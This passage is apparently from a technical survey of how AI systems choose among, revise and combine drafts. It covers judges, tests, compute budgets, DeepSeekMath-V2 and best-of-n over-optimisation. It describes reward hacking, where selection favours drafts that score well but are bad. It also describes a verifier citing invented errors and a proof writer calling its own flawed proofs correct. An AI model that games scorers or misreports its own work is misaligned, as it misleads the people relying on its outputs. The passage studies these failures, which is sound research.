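A judge that scores each draft separately needs only one call per draft, and the calls can run at the same time. Each draft can be scored as soon as it is finished, so a revision loop can use the score to decide whether to continue. But the same draft might get 7 out of 10 in one call and 8 in the next, and that difference may be larger than the difference between two drafts.

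In pairwise comparison, a judge sees two drafts in the same prompt and picks the better one. The judge can then focus on their differences, which should help with revisions that share most of their text. But comparing every pair of n drafts takes n(n − 1)/2 calls. A knockout tournament takes only n − 1, but one bad comparison can eliminate the best draft.

Two earlier studies of mathematical proofs had disagreed about which approach was better. Mahdavi and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models on two sets of problems, and neither approach was consistently better. Scoring proofs on a seven-point scale also didn't consistently find more correct proofs than a right-or-wrong verdict. One of the sets had only 29 problems, and only 14 of those had any correct proof to choose. Each problem in that set changed a method's score by 3.4 percentage points, so small differences between methods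 mean little.

With many candidates, the number of model calls matters more than small differences in accuracy between approaches. For 256 proofs, comparing every pair would take 32,640 calls, and judging each proof 32 times would take 8,192. Mahdavi and colleagues combined the two approaches. A knockout tournament cuts the 256 proofs to 16 with 240 comparisons, and the judge then scores each remaining proof 32 times, for 752 calls in total.

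On competition problems with numerical answers, this kind of combination clearly beat majority voting. On one hard Olympiad problem, it chose a correct proof half the time, while the simpler method never did. That is only one problem, but selection is most valuable in cases like this, where the model can produce a correct proof but usually doesn't. DeepSeekMath-V2 also selects among proofs, as part of a larger process that revises them.

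A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicts how well it will select among drafts. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a trivial rule that rejects a proof if the problem contains the word "triangle", and otherwise accepts it only if the proof contains a row of three dashes. On one set of proofs, the rule matched human verdicts 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1 did. It worked because models often failed at geometry, and because the models that wrote the best proofs often separated sections with dashes.

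A rule that judges drafts by topic or formatting is nearly useless for choosing among drafts of the same task, because they share a topic and, when the same model wrote them, tend to share formatting. A scorer for a revise-and-select loop therefore needs testing on sets of drafts for the same task, to measure how often it ranks a correct draft above an incorrect one.

### Running tests

Running code drafts against tests can settle questions that a judge would have to guess at, but only if the tests cover the behaviour that matters. A project's existing tests mostly check that old features still work, so a draft that changes nothing may pass them all without fixing the reported bug. Someone has to write new tests for the bug, and tests written by a model can be wrong.

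Some open-source coding agents therefore combine tests with a judge. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a procedure works with 16 independent attempts. A model reads and scores every attempt and keeps the best eight. The software then runs the project's own tests on those eight, followed by tests that another model has written for the task. It uses the first model's scores to choose among the attempts that are left.

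This checking can use more tokens than writing the attempts. For one agent, DeepSWE-Preview, generating 16 attempts took about 850,000 tokens per task, and choosing among them took about 1,050,000. Most of the tokens used for choosing went to having a model reread everything the agent had done, including the files it had opened and the output of its commands.

Han, Jin and colleagues replaced that first reading with a filter that takes little compute. While the agent works, its model computes lists of numbers that represent the text so far. The filter compares these with stored lists from past attempts that succeeded or failed, and also uses a small trained scorer. This cut the tokens used for selection to about 392,000 per task, while the share of problems solved went from 59.3% to 60.1%. The filter needs access to the model's internal numbers, so it works only with models that the developer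 can run directly.

Discarding half the attempts rarely removes every right one. On tasks where at least one of the 16 attempts was right, the filter kept a right one 97.7% of the time. Discarding eight at random would have done so 93.2% of the time, which suggests that most of the tasks the agent could solve had several right attempts. In selection, recognising a right attempt in the pool is harder than keeping one there.

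### Selection gains for agents in 2026

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-looking recent result. Its agent solved 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt and 68.2% when a scorer chose among eight attempts. The scorer is a language model trained to predict what the tests would report, without running any code. It makes three predictions for each attempt and selects the attempt with the highest average. The researchers then run the real tests to grade the selected attempt.

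But this scorer's prompt contains the reference solution to the bug and the hidden tests that decide the final grade, and a user with a new bug has neither. The 13-point gain therefore shows how much an imperfect scorer can improve the result when it has the answers, and how much room for improvement there was among the eight attempts. Two other scorers, which use the record of the agent's work, chose from the same attempts and reached 59.4% and 59.6%. Their gains of about 4.5 points are a better guide to what selection would add in practice.

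*SWE-Master* also uses the SWE-World scorer, so the same caution applies to its results. Selecting among eight attempts raised its agent's score from 61.4% to 70.8%, while perfect selection would have raised it to 76.2%. The scorer therefore achieved only about 64% of the possible gain, even with the answer key.

Other agents have gained a good deal from selection. Sun and colleagues list published results in which choosing among 16 attempts raised DeepSWE-Preview's score from 42.2% to 59.0% and SWE-Lego's from 52.6% to 58.8%. These agents differ in training and software as well as in how they select attempts, so the figures can't be used to rank the selection methods.

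NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a test in which the model that made the attempts also chose among them, with no extra training. Acting as the verifier, the model sees two attempts at a time and grades both on whether they meet the task's requirements, whether their output supports success, and whether any errors remain unresolved. The software uses the probabilities the model gives to all 20 possible grades instead of just its top choice, which preserves small preferences that a single grade would lose.

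The verifier grades each pair in both orders, to reduce any preference for whichever attempt comes first. The software averages the results into scores Rᵢ and Rⱼ between 0 and 1, and converts the difference into a probability that attempt i is better:

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ))).

With five attempts, the tournament first arranges them in a ring and compares each with its neighbours. It then compares the top two with all the others and selects the attempt with the highest average preference.

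| Benchmark | Attempts | Average attempt (%) | Selected attempt (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software tasks) | 5 | 24.6 | 34.5 | 9.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 5 | 62.7 | 71.9 | 9.2 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 3 | 71.5 | 79.8 | 8.3 |

Choosing among three attempts gained much less on three versions of SWE-bench: 1.1 points on Verified, 1.9 on Multilingual and 2.4 on Pro. A small gain can mean that the pool rarely contained a right attempt when the average attempt was wrong, or that the verifier did not pick the right one. Developers can tell which by comparing the selected score with coverage. On BrowseComp, selection recovered about 70% of the gap between an average attempt and a perfect choice, which puts the perfect choice at about 83%. A better verifier could add only another 3 or 4 points there, and further gains would need more or better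 attempts.

NVIDIA's results are encouraging for developers who don't have a stronger model or an answer key. They are also some evidence against the idea that a model can't judge its own work. Huang and colleagues found that models often made their answers worse when reviewing them one at a time. In NVIDIA's setup, the model only has to choose one finished attempt over another, which can't make either one worse, and it can see the output of the commands that each attempt ran.

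### Returning the best-scored draft or the last one

All these agents chose among independent attempts, so their gains don't carry over directly to revision chains. Drafts in a chain are usually more alike, which leaves less to choose from. But the last draft can be worse than the first, and selection can then pick the earlier one.

Tripathy and Krishnan's image task comes close to a direct comparison, although it uses a perfect scorer. Always choosing the best of the three boxes scored 18.0 points higher than keeping the last one, but only 2.4 points higher than keeping the first. Nearly all of the gain over the last box came from avoiding harmful revisions, and keeping the first box would have achieved most of it without any revision or scoring.

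Comparing the selected draft only with the last one can make a scorer look much more useful than it is. An evaluation should also compare the selected draft with the first draft and with one picked at random from the chain. If the best-scored draft is no better than a random one, the scorer adds nothing, even if the draft it picks is much better than the last.

A developer can test this using only the drafts the loop produces. They run the loop on a few hundred tasks, store every draft with its score, and then grade all the drafts with a separate measure, such as hidden tests or a person's judgement. For the worked example at the start, the results would look like this.

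| Which draft the loop returns | Right (%) |
|---|---|
| First | 60.0 |
| Last of four | 60.0 |
| Random | 60.0 |
| Best-scored, with the 80% and 20% scorer | 69.2 |
| Perfect choice | 75.4 |

If the draft with the highest score is much worse than the best draft available, the loop needs a better scorer. If the best draft is barely better than the first, a better scorer will help little, and the loop needs drafts that differ more from each other.

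## Fresh drafts or further revisions: dividing a fixed budget

A scorer can choose only among the drafts a developer has generated. With ten more model calls, the developer could generate ten fresh drafts, run five rounds of critique and revision, or generate a few drafts and check each one several times. Many published comparisons don't help with this choice because they gave one method a larger budget than the other.

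### What makes a comparison fair

Self-Refine beat four independent ChatGPT drafts in a comparison with unequal budgets. A full Self-Refine run can take nine calls, with longer prompts each round, while the four drafts took four short calls and no scorer chose among them. The test therefore doesn't show whether a larger set of drafts on the same budget, with a scorer picking the best, would have done as well.

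A fair comparison between fresh drafts and further revisions gives both methods the same budget and counts every critique, every scorer call and all the text the model rereads toward it. Both methods also need the same rule for turning drafts into an answer. If one method takes a vote among several revision chains and the other returns a single fresh draft, part of the difference in results comes from the vote.

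The best way to divide a budget can depend on whether it is measured in compute, money or time. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) measures compute by counting the arithmetic for every token the model processes, including prompts and discarded text. By this measure, rereading a 500-token draft takes about as much compute as writing one. Companies that sell access to models usually charge less for reading than for writing. Reading is also faster, because a model can process many tokens of existing text at once but normally writes them one at a time. Fresh drafts can save time too, because separate machines can write them simultaneously, while each revision has to wait for the one before it.

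The best division may also vary by question. Bilal and colleagues describe an influential 2024 method by Snell and colleagues that uses a trained scorer and a problem's predicted difficulty to divide compute between sampling and revision. Any drafts or scorer calls used to estimate difficulty should also count toward the budget.

### What the next call buys

Suppose a reliable test has just rejected a draft. Let q be the chance that a fresh draft is right on a task where the first one failed, and let f be the fix rate. If a fresh draft costs d, and a revision with its critique costs r, revision gives more right answers for the money when

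f / r > q / d.

q is usually lower than the accuracy of first drafts because failures are concentrated on hard tasks. The earlier model, which solves half its tasks 95% of the time and the other half 25% of the time, gets 60% of first drafts right, but a fresh draft after a failure succeeds only about 29% of the time. If a critique and revision together use twice as much of the budget as a draft, the fix rate has to exceed 59% for revision to be a better use of the budget than fresh drafts. If a test report serves as the critique, the critique and revision use little more than one draft does, and a fix rate somewhat above 29% is enough.

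This rule applies when the loop can tell right drafts from wrong ones. Otherwise the break rate matters as well.

### Revising until nothing changes

The method of Bilal and colleagues revises each draft only until the text stops changing. It starts with four independent drafts. For each one, the model receives the question, the draft and an instruction to correct any errors or, if there are none, to copy the draft exactly. The software always takes the model's most probable next token, so the same prompt produces the same revision. Once a revision matches its input, more rounds would change nothing, so the method counts that draft's answer as one vote and starts a fresh draft in its place. When the compute runs out, the method returns the most common answer.

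One problem is to identify the type of curve described by (x/2 − 3)² + y² = 10, which is an ellipse. A vote among 61 fresh drafts gave "circle" by 34 to 27, while the revising method gave "ellipse" by 13 to 5. In one of its chains, the first two revisions rewrote most of the solution so that the working correctly identified an ellipse, but they left the final answer as "circle". The third revision corrected the answer, and the fourth changed nothing.

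Revision had no such advantage across whole problem sets. The table shows the percentage of problems Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered correctly at the largest compute budget. Every column uses a majority vote.

| Problem set | Revise until the text stops changing | Revise until the answer stops changing | Fresh drafts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.0 | 84.6 | 84.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 47.6 | 49.9 | 49.9 |
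| AMC 2023 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 18.7 | 17.3 | 18.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.0 | 22.0 | 25.3 |
| GSM8K | 94.5 | 95.3 | 95.2 |

Revision used budget that could have gone to more votes. On MATH500, the revising method collected about 16 votes per problem and the fresh-draft method about 97. Stopping earlier, as in the middle column, left budget for more drafts and usually did slightly better. The AIME and AMC sets have only 30 or 40 problems each, so small differences there mean little.

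Starting new drafts in place of finished ones added 3 to 6 points, while revising the first four drafts added at most 2.5.

Across models and tasks, the results depended on whether revision fixed more answers than it broke. When fixes outnumbered breaks by more than 0.25% of all revisions, the revising method beat the vote by 1.3 points on average. It lost by 8.7 points when revision broke more answers than it fixed. On a set of logic and spatial puzzles, voting was better for all five models tested, by up to 20.4 points.

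In two settings, revision helped Gemma 4 by 7.0 and 14.5 points because it fixed the format of the answers, not the reasoning. Only 37–41% of the model's fresh drafts gave the final answer in the required format, compared with 98–100% after revision. Asking more clearly for the format would probably have taken less compute.

Revision saved time on a single machine. The method checks up to 32 tokens of the old draft at once, so confirming an unchanged 512-token draft takes 17 steps instead of 513. On some of the MATH500 problems, revision typically took 78.5 seconds per question, while voting took 176.5 seconds for the same accuracy. But when the researchers limited both methods to the same number of sequential steps, voting matched revision's accuracy with less than half the compute.

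### When a single chain beats a vote

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a better result from revision in *Beyond Self-Consistency*. They tested Qwen3-4B on problems from two 2026 mathematics competitions. After a first attempt, the model tried each problem ten more times, always with its latest solution in view, and the method returned the last answer. Average accuracy rose from 53.8% to 63.6%.

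By its fifth attempt, the chain had beaten a vote among ten fresh answers while generating 68.6% fewer tokens. Its attempts were therefore about 37% shorter on average than the fresh answers, presumably because the model could reuse steps it had already worked out. When the chain and the vote used about as many tokens as each other, the chain was 2.1 points ahead. That lead is little more than one problem out of about 60, so the token saving is the stronger result.

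The prompt seems to have helped. It labeled the old solution "a previous attempt", did not indicate whether it was right, and instructed the model to solve the problem independently. Each revision was therefore close to a fresh attempt made with the old solution in view. Asking the model to check and correct the old solution gave 60.4%, and showing it only the old final answer gave 59.3%.

On average, a step in the main version corrected 3.8% of wrong answers and made 2.0% of right answers wrong, so the break-even accuracy is about 65%. The chain started well below that level, so it had room to improve.

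Bilal and colleagues tried a similar chain with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got the opposite result. Their prompt told the model which round it was on and asked it to continue from the corrected reasoning. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 79.3% to 59.0% as the budget grew. The two chains used different models, prompts and problems, and Wu and colleagues also allowed much longer solutions, so we can't attribute the opposite results to any one of these differences.

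In the earlier comparison for GPT-OSS-20B, revision lowered accuracy and voting raised it. That comparison somewhat favours voting, because Cheng and colleagues averaged the accuracy of 16 revision chains instead of taking a vote among them. But the chains also became less accurate than their own first drafts, and the missing vote doesn't explain that.

In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested three explanations for why fresh drafts usually do better than revisions: the final vote, the longer prompts that revision needs, and the narrower range of ideas a model tries after seeing an earlier answer. They used several model families, including Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5, on mathematics and code. The narrower range of ideas mattered most, and the other two did not seem to be the main causes.

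Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, measured how quickly this narrowing happens. They grouped answers with similar meanings and looked for groups that a run rarely left once it had entered. Across 27 combinations of method, model and problem set, 53.8% of runs reached such a group within their first four steps. Not all of these runs had failed, since some settled on a right answer. But they estimate that at least 7.7% of the groups in which runs ended held wrong answers even though the same model could reach a right one.

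### Spending on checks instead

Once there are several drafts to choose from, a better scorer may be worth more than another draft or revision. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for this. Suppose a share p of drafts is right, and the scorer accepts a share t of right drafts and a share w of wrong ones. The loop writes n independent drafts and returns a random one from those the scorer accepts, or fails if it accepts none. On tasks of equal difficulty, the chance of returning a right draft is

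(tp / v) × (1 − (1 − v)ⁿ), where v = tp + w(1 − p).

Here v is the chance that the scorer accepts any given draft, and tp / v is the share of accepted drafts that are right. The second factor is the chance that the scorer accepts at least one draft. More drafts bring this factor closer to 1 but don't change tp / v, so the chance of success can't rise above tp / v.

With p = 25%, t = 80% and w = 20%, that ceiling is about 57%. The success rate is 20% with one draft, 47% with four and 55% with eight. Doubling to sixteen adds less than 2 percentage points. If the scorer accepted 5% of wrong drafts instead of 20%, eight drafts would succeed about 75% of the time.

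Real scorers can fall far short of coverage. Iyengar found that with 10,000 drafts per problem from Llama 3 8B, coverage on a set of mathematics problems reached 98%, while a majority vote stayed near 43%.

Extra checks help when their mistakes differ. Iyengar used verdicts from eight model judges on two sets of questions. On graduate-level science questions with 64 drafts each, using the majority verdict from nine judge calls instead of a single verdict raised success by 4.8 points. On mathematics questions, it made almost no difference, because a third of the wrong answers were marked correct by at least six of the eight judges.

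Even on the science questions, nine calls were too many when each one used as much of the budget as a draft. The best number of calls changed with the budget. Always using nine scored 3.8 points lower than the best division of the same budget, and always using one scored 2.6 points lower.

A strict scorer can also do harm when there is no other draft to return. When an agent made only one attempt at each software bug, requiring a score of at least 0.5 cut its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the scorer rejected some correct repairs. Filtering became useful with two or more attempts.

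Iyengar's planner uses a pilot instead of a fixed rule to divide the budget. The pilot uses tasks with known answers, typically with 8 to 64 drafts each, to estimate how hard the tasks are and how often the scorer errs. The planner then predicts how well different combinations of models, drafts and checks will do. On new tasks, it came within about 0.8 points of the best combination, while every fixed rule in the study lost 2.5 points or more in at least one case. The planner doesn't consider revision, but a pilot can similarly measure how often revision fixes a wrong draft or breaks a correct one.

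It can also help to stop early on some tasks and use the leftover budget on others. On programming problems, stopping as soon as a draft passed the tests and moving the remaining budget to unsolved tasks raised success by 0.56 points without increasing the total budget. The gain was small because most of the remaining tasks were too hard for any of the models.

### Combining drafts

A third option is to give the model several drafts and have it write a new one. In the meetings example, the first draft merged back-to-back meetings correctly but didn't sort the list, and the third sorted the list but kept back-to-back meetings separate. Both failed the tests, so a scorer could not have picked a correct one. A model given both drafts could combine the first's merging rule with the third's sorting.

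Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a loop:

1. The model writes 16 independent drafts.
2. The software makes 16 random groups of four from them. A draft can be in several groups.
3. For each group, the model reads the question and the four drafts and writes an improved solution.
4. The 16 new solutions replace the old ones, and the loop returns to step 2.
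5. After ten steps, the software returns one of the final solutions at random.

The small groups keep the prompts short, and the larger pool keeps more ideas available. Because the choice at the end is random and uses no scorer, any improvement has to come from the combining. The following results, in percent, are for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

| Task | Single draft | One revision chain | Majority vote | Combine once | Combine repeatedly |
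|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 43.9 | 53.3 | 68.3 | 56.5 | 73.2 |
| Harvard-MIT 2025 | 27.2 | 39.2 | 35.0 | 36.2 | 47.6 |
| Programming | 49.6 | 51.4 | – | 51.9 | 56.7 |
| Puzzle games | 53.9 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 69.0 |
| Graduate-level knowledge | 41.9 | 43.5 | 48.2 | 45.9 | 47.4 |

The vote used 160 drafts, the same number that repeated combining generated in total. The budgets still weren't quite equal, because every combining prompt also contained four earlier solutions. The revision chain had only ten steps, so the table is weak evidence of how combining compares with revision on an equal budget.

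A separate test in the same study gives a fairer comparison for revision. Venkatraman and colleagues fixed the pool at 16 and varied how many drafts the model saw at each step. Showing the model one draft at a time amounts to running 16 separate revision chains. Going from one draft to two improved results the most, and on most tasks going beyond three added little.

Combining solutions made a scorer much less necessary. Over successive rounds, the accuracy of an average solution rose towards the coverage of the pool, while coverage stayed roughly level on mathematics and fell by 6–8% on programming. This suggests that the loop mainly spread correct ideas from the first drafts through the pool, and less often solved problems that every first draft had got wrong. A larger first pool therefore raises the limit on accuracy, but good ideas need more rounds to spread through it.

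### Combining against revision at equal cost

*ODSA* (Meng and Zhang, 2026) gave several methods nearly the same budget per problem. Each method ran three times on 50 hard, expert-written questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 50 programming problems. In each test, one model did all the work, including judging. The revision method was Self-Refine, run for many rounds without early stopping and with the whole history visible to the model.

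The table gives the percentage solved. In "Best-of-n", the model read summaries of the drafts, or the programs themselves, and picked one. In "Combine once", it read the same material and wrote a new answer.

| Model and task | Single draft | Repeated revision | Majority vote | Best-of-n | Combine once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, exam | 42.7 | 54.0 | 44.7 | 37.3 | 60.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, exam | 45.3 | 44.0 | 49.3 | 53.3 | 52.7 |
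| DeepSeek V4 Flash, exam | 62.0 | 64.0 | 65.3 | 74.7 | 69.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, programming | 81.3 | 90.0 | – | 78.7 | 90.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, programming | 86.7 | 73.3 | – | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, programming | 98.7 | 95.3 | – | 99.3 | 98.7 |

Much of the disagreement about revision comes from differences between models. With the same prompts and problems, repeated revision raised Gemma's exam score by more than 11 points and lowered GPT-OSS-120B's programming score by more than 13. Nobody ran the programs before the final grading, so the critiques of the code contained no test results. Running real tests between revisions might have helped GPT-OSS-120B.

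Gemma's low best-of-n score on the exam came mostly from a software problem. The model often explained its choice in a sentence, and the program took the first number in that sentence as the pick. This is a good reason to read some of a scorer's replies before deciding that selection doesn't work.

Combining once never did worse than a single draft and gained 7.4 points on average. Best-of-n gained 2.4 and repeated revision 0.7. A single problem changes a run's score by two points, so small differences in the table are unreliable, but the consistency of the gains from combining is encouraging.

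Meng and Zhang's own method, ODSA, has another copy of the model decide how to use the budget. This manager can request a fresh draft that takes a particular approach, have a worker combine several drafts, or propose a final answer, which another worker then tries to refute. If that worker disputes the answer, ODSA adds its correction to the pool of drafts and continues.

ODSA gained 9.0 points on average, only slightly more than combining once did. Removing its checks or its suggested approaches helped some models and hurt others, and removing the combining step lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. A developer could reasonably try the simpler method first.

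Repeatedly combining drafts can still get stuck on a wrong answer. Rance and colleagues tested the method of Venkatraman and colleagues with 12 drafts and five steps. Between 61% and 89% of runs settled within four steps, depending on the model and task.

Switching between models made early settling less common for every method in the study, by 21.2 points on average. At each call, the software chose at random among GPT-OSS-120B and two weaker models, Gemma 3 12B and Granite 4.1 8B. Runs that switched models also produced right answers to more problems than the same number of fresh drafts from the same three models.

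But the weaker models also changed correct answers to wrong ones more often, and in the simple version GPT-OSS-120B alone had the highest final accuracy. A schedule that balanced mixing models against using the strong one beat GPT-OSS-120B alone by 2.2 points on Olympiad questions and 2.3 on puzzle games. This suggests mixing models early, while new ideas are still needed, and using the strongest model towards the end.

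### A worked case: DeepSeekMath-V2

The most elaborate of these loops writes mathematical proofs. A wrong proof can look convincing, so most of the effort goes into checking. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a verifier to check proofs. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. The mathematicians gave a complete proof 1, a sound proof with small gaps 0.5, and a badly flawed proof 0.

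The verifier had to list a proof's faults and give it a grade. In training, its reward was 1 minus the distance between its grade and the expert's. This reward didn't depend on whether the faults it listed were real, so a verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0 while citing an invented error, which would be useless to a reviser.

Shao and colleagues therefore used reports graded by the experts to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the faults listed in the verifier's report exist and justify the grade. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so an accurate grade with invented reasons received little reward. The average quality of the reports, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades remained as accurate as before.

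Next they trained the proof writer. Before this training, it tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find faults. Its new task was to write a proof and then an assessment of that proof. If the output had the right format, the reward was

0.76 × (proof grade) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own grade × quality of its assessment).

A flawed proof scores 0 if the writer presents it as perfect and 0.24 if the writer gives a fully accurate account of its faults. A complete proof that the writer correctly recognises as complete scores 1, so the writer gains much more from repairing a flawed proof than from only admitting its faults.

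As the writer improved, the verifier needed harder examples. The researchers ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to check any faults it reported. A proof received a low grade if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports, and a 1 if it confirmed none. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced the human graders. The finished model could write and check proofs.

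#### Up to eight attempts in sequence

In the simpler of two tests, the model wrote a proof and assessed it, then received both the proof and the assessment and tried again. It stopped when it gave a proof full marks or had made eight attempts. The researchers ran 32 of these chains of attempts for each of the 31 problems on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist.

Average grades rose substantially as the limit increased from one attempt to eight. Among the 32 chains, the proof with the highest self-assigned grade scored much higher than the average proof. But the final grades came from a vote among 32 reports by the model's own verifier, so mathematicians might not have seen the same improvement.

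#### A pool of proofs

For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues used a larger search:

1. The model writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times.
2. The software keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average grades.
3. It pairs each proof with eight of its reports, preferring reports that found a fault.
4. For each of the 512 pairs, the model writes a revised proof, which joins the pool.
5. The search returns to step 2. It ends when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

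This design pursues many approaches at once and revises each in response to several different criticisms. Most of the calls are checks. If every revised proof also gets 64 checks, a full 16-round search requires 8,192 revisions and more than 500,000 checks for one problem.

Here mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in North America, the model solved 11 of 12 problems completely and the last with minor errors, scoring 118 out of 120. The best human score was 90. The model also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it earned partial credit on another. These results show that the trained verifier was reliable enough to guide a very large search.

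Shao and colleagues don't show how much each part contributed. They report no search that spent the same budget only on fresh proofs, or one that revised proofs without the fault reports. They also don't test the pool search with an untrained verifier or with fewer checks per proof. The 118 points therefore reflect the combined effect of the trained writer, the trained verifier, the revisions and a great deal of compute. A developer who copies the five steps with an ordinary model as judge shouldn't expect the same benefit.

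### How to divide the budget

The best way to divide the budget is to run a pilot on tasks with known answers. The developer generates several fresh drafts for each task, revises each draft once, scores all the drafts and revisions, and records how much of the budget each step uses. The results show how often revision fixes a wrong draft or breaks a right one, how often a fresh draft succeeds after an earlier one has failed, and what shares of right and wrong drafts the scorer accepts.

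If first drafts are usually right, most tasks need only one. A reliable scorer can pick out the failures for a second attempt.

On harder tasks, where drafts differ and some are right, more fresh drafts should come first. The developer can add them until they stop solving additional tasks or the scorer becomes the limiting factor. The next call should go to revision when a test or a knowledgeable critic has found a specific fault and f / r is higher than q / d. This ratio condition often holds for long work that is nearly finished, because a small repair uses much less of the budget than a new draft.

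If all the drafts fail in the same way, using a different model, giving a new instruction or supplying missing information about the task is more likely to help than generating more drafts in the same way. If the drafts contain different useful parts, combining two to four drafts is worth trying.

When the drafts include correct answers but the loop returns wrong ones, the budget should go to scoring. Checking each draft several times helps if the results for wrong drafts often vary. If a wrong draft passes nearly every time, the loop needs a different kind of check, such as running the code.

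Without a pilot study, a sensible starting point is to write four fresh drafts and run any available tests. If a draft passes, the loop can return it. If none passes, the loop can revise the most promising draft using the test report. If there are no tests, it can combine the four drafts once, then stop.

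## When more selection makes the output worse

With some scorers, generating too many drafts wastes part of the budget and also makes the output worse. The score of the returned draft keeps rising while its true quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### A rare kind of draft that scores too well

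In the earlier model, where normally distributed errors were equally large for good and bad drafts, noise reduced the gain from selection but never reversed it. The gain can become very small. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) covers robots that sample several possible actions and take the one with the best predicted score. In its tests with output noise, robots safely completed 44.5% of tasks when they took the top-scoring action and 43.8% without selection.

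Errors are more dangerous when they are concentrated among the highest-scored drafts. Suppose an agent writes research summaries and a judge scores them. One summary in a hundred contains an invented statistic, which makes it look unusually well supported.

| Kind of summary | Share of drafts | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79% | 50 | 50 |
| Good | 20% | 80 | 80 |
| With an invented statistic | 1% | 95 | 10 |

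The judge is exactly right about 99% of the summaries, but it selects a summary with an invented statistic whenever the set of n summaries contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Drafts | Returns an ordinary summary (%) | Returns a good one (%) | Returns an invented statistic (%) | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0 | 20.0 | 1.0 | 56.5 | 55.6 |
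| 4 | 39.0 | 57.1 | 3.9 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 81.0 | 9.6 | 78.6 | 70.5 |
| 16 | 2.3 | 82.8 | 14.9 | 81.5 | 68.9 |
| 64 | 0.0 | 52.6 | 47.4 | 87.1 | 46.8 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 92.4 | 93.9 | 15.3 |

With up to ten drafts, selection mostly replaces ordinary summaries with good ones. Beyond ten, few ordinary summaries are left to replace, and selection mainly replaces good summaries with flawed ones. With 43 or more drafts, the loop does worse than if it had returned its first draft.

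Given two summaries of different kinds, the judge scores the better one higher 94% of the time, so an ordinary test would not reveal the problem. The error does harm because it places flawed summaries above good ones. If the judge gave the flawed summaries 70 instead of 95, it would still overrate them badly, but they would never outscore a good summary, and more drafts would always help.

### Quality at the top of the ranking

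Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out the general rule. Imagine lining up all the drafts a model might write for a task, from the lowest score to the highest. Let u be a position in that line, from 0 to 1, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of the drafts there. The average quality of the draft that best-of-n returns is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

As the number of drafts n grows, the weight n uⁿ⁻¹ moves towards the top of the line. For the research summaries, Q is 50 up to u = 0.79, 80 from there to u = 0.99, and 10 above that. With 64 drafts, almost half the weight falls on the top 1%, where Q is 10.

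Gui and colleagues prove that V, the average quality of the selected draft as the number of drafts grows, can't switch between rising and falling more often than Q, the average quality of drafts at each score. However noisy the scorer is, extra drafts can lower average quality only if Q falls somewhere as the score rises.

The smaller the share of faulty drafts that rank at the top, the more drafts it takes before quality starts to fall. In the research summaries that share is 1%, and quality starts to fall after about ten drafts. A developer who tried only up to ten would see steady improvement and might reasonably but wrongly expect it to continue.

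Can noise alone bend Q downwards? It depends on how common very large errors are. Gui and colleagues assume that true quality has an upper and a lower limit and that errors are independent of it. They find three outcomes:

- With normal errors, quality keeps rising towards the best the model can produce. Very large errors are so rare that a good draft with a smaller error is a much likelier explanation for an extreme score.
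- With errors from a Laplace distribution, which produces large errors more often, quality rises and then levels off.
- With heavy-tailed errors, where huge mistakes are more common still, quality can rise and then sink back towards that of an average draft. A bad draft is then almost as likely as a good one to get an extreme score.

So independent noise can eventually eliminate the gain from selection, but in this model it doesn't push quality below that of the average draft. Quality can fall below that level when the scorer's errors vary most on bad drafts. The most overrated drafts are then bad ones, and even normally distributed errors can make best-of-n worse than a random pick.

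Real scorers often have a similar weakness. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a model with a problem in mathematics, formal proofs or programming. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out.

The average matters most when there are few drafts. Going from one draft to two raises accuracy if a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. With many drafts the spread matters more, because the winner comes from the extremes. If both sets of scores are normal, the best wrong score catches up with the best right score at roughly

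n* = exp[(μ₁ − μ₀)² / (2(σ₀ − σ₁)²)],

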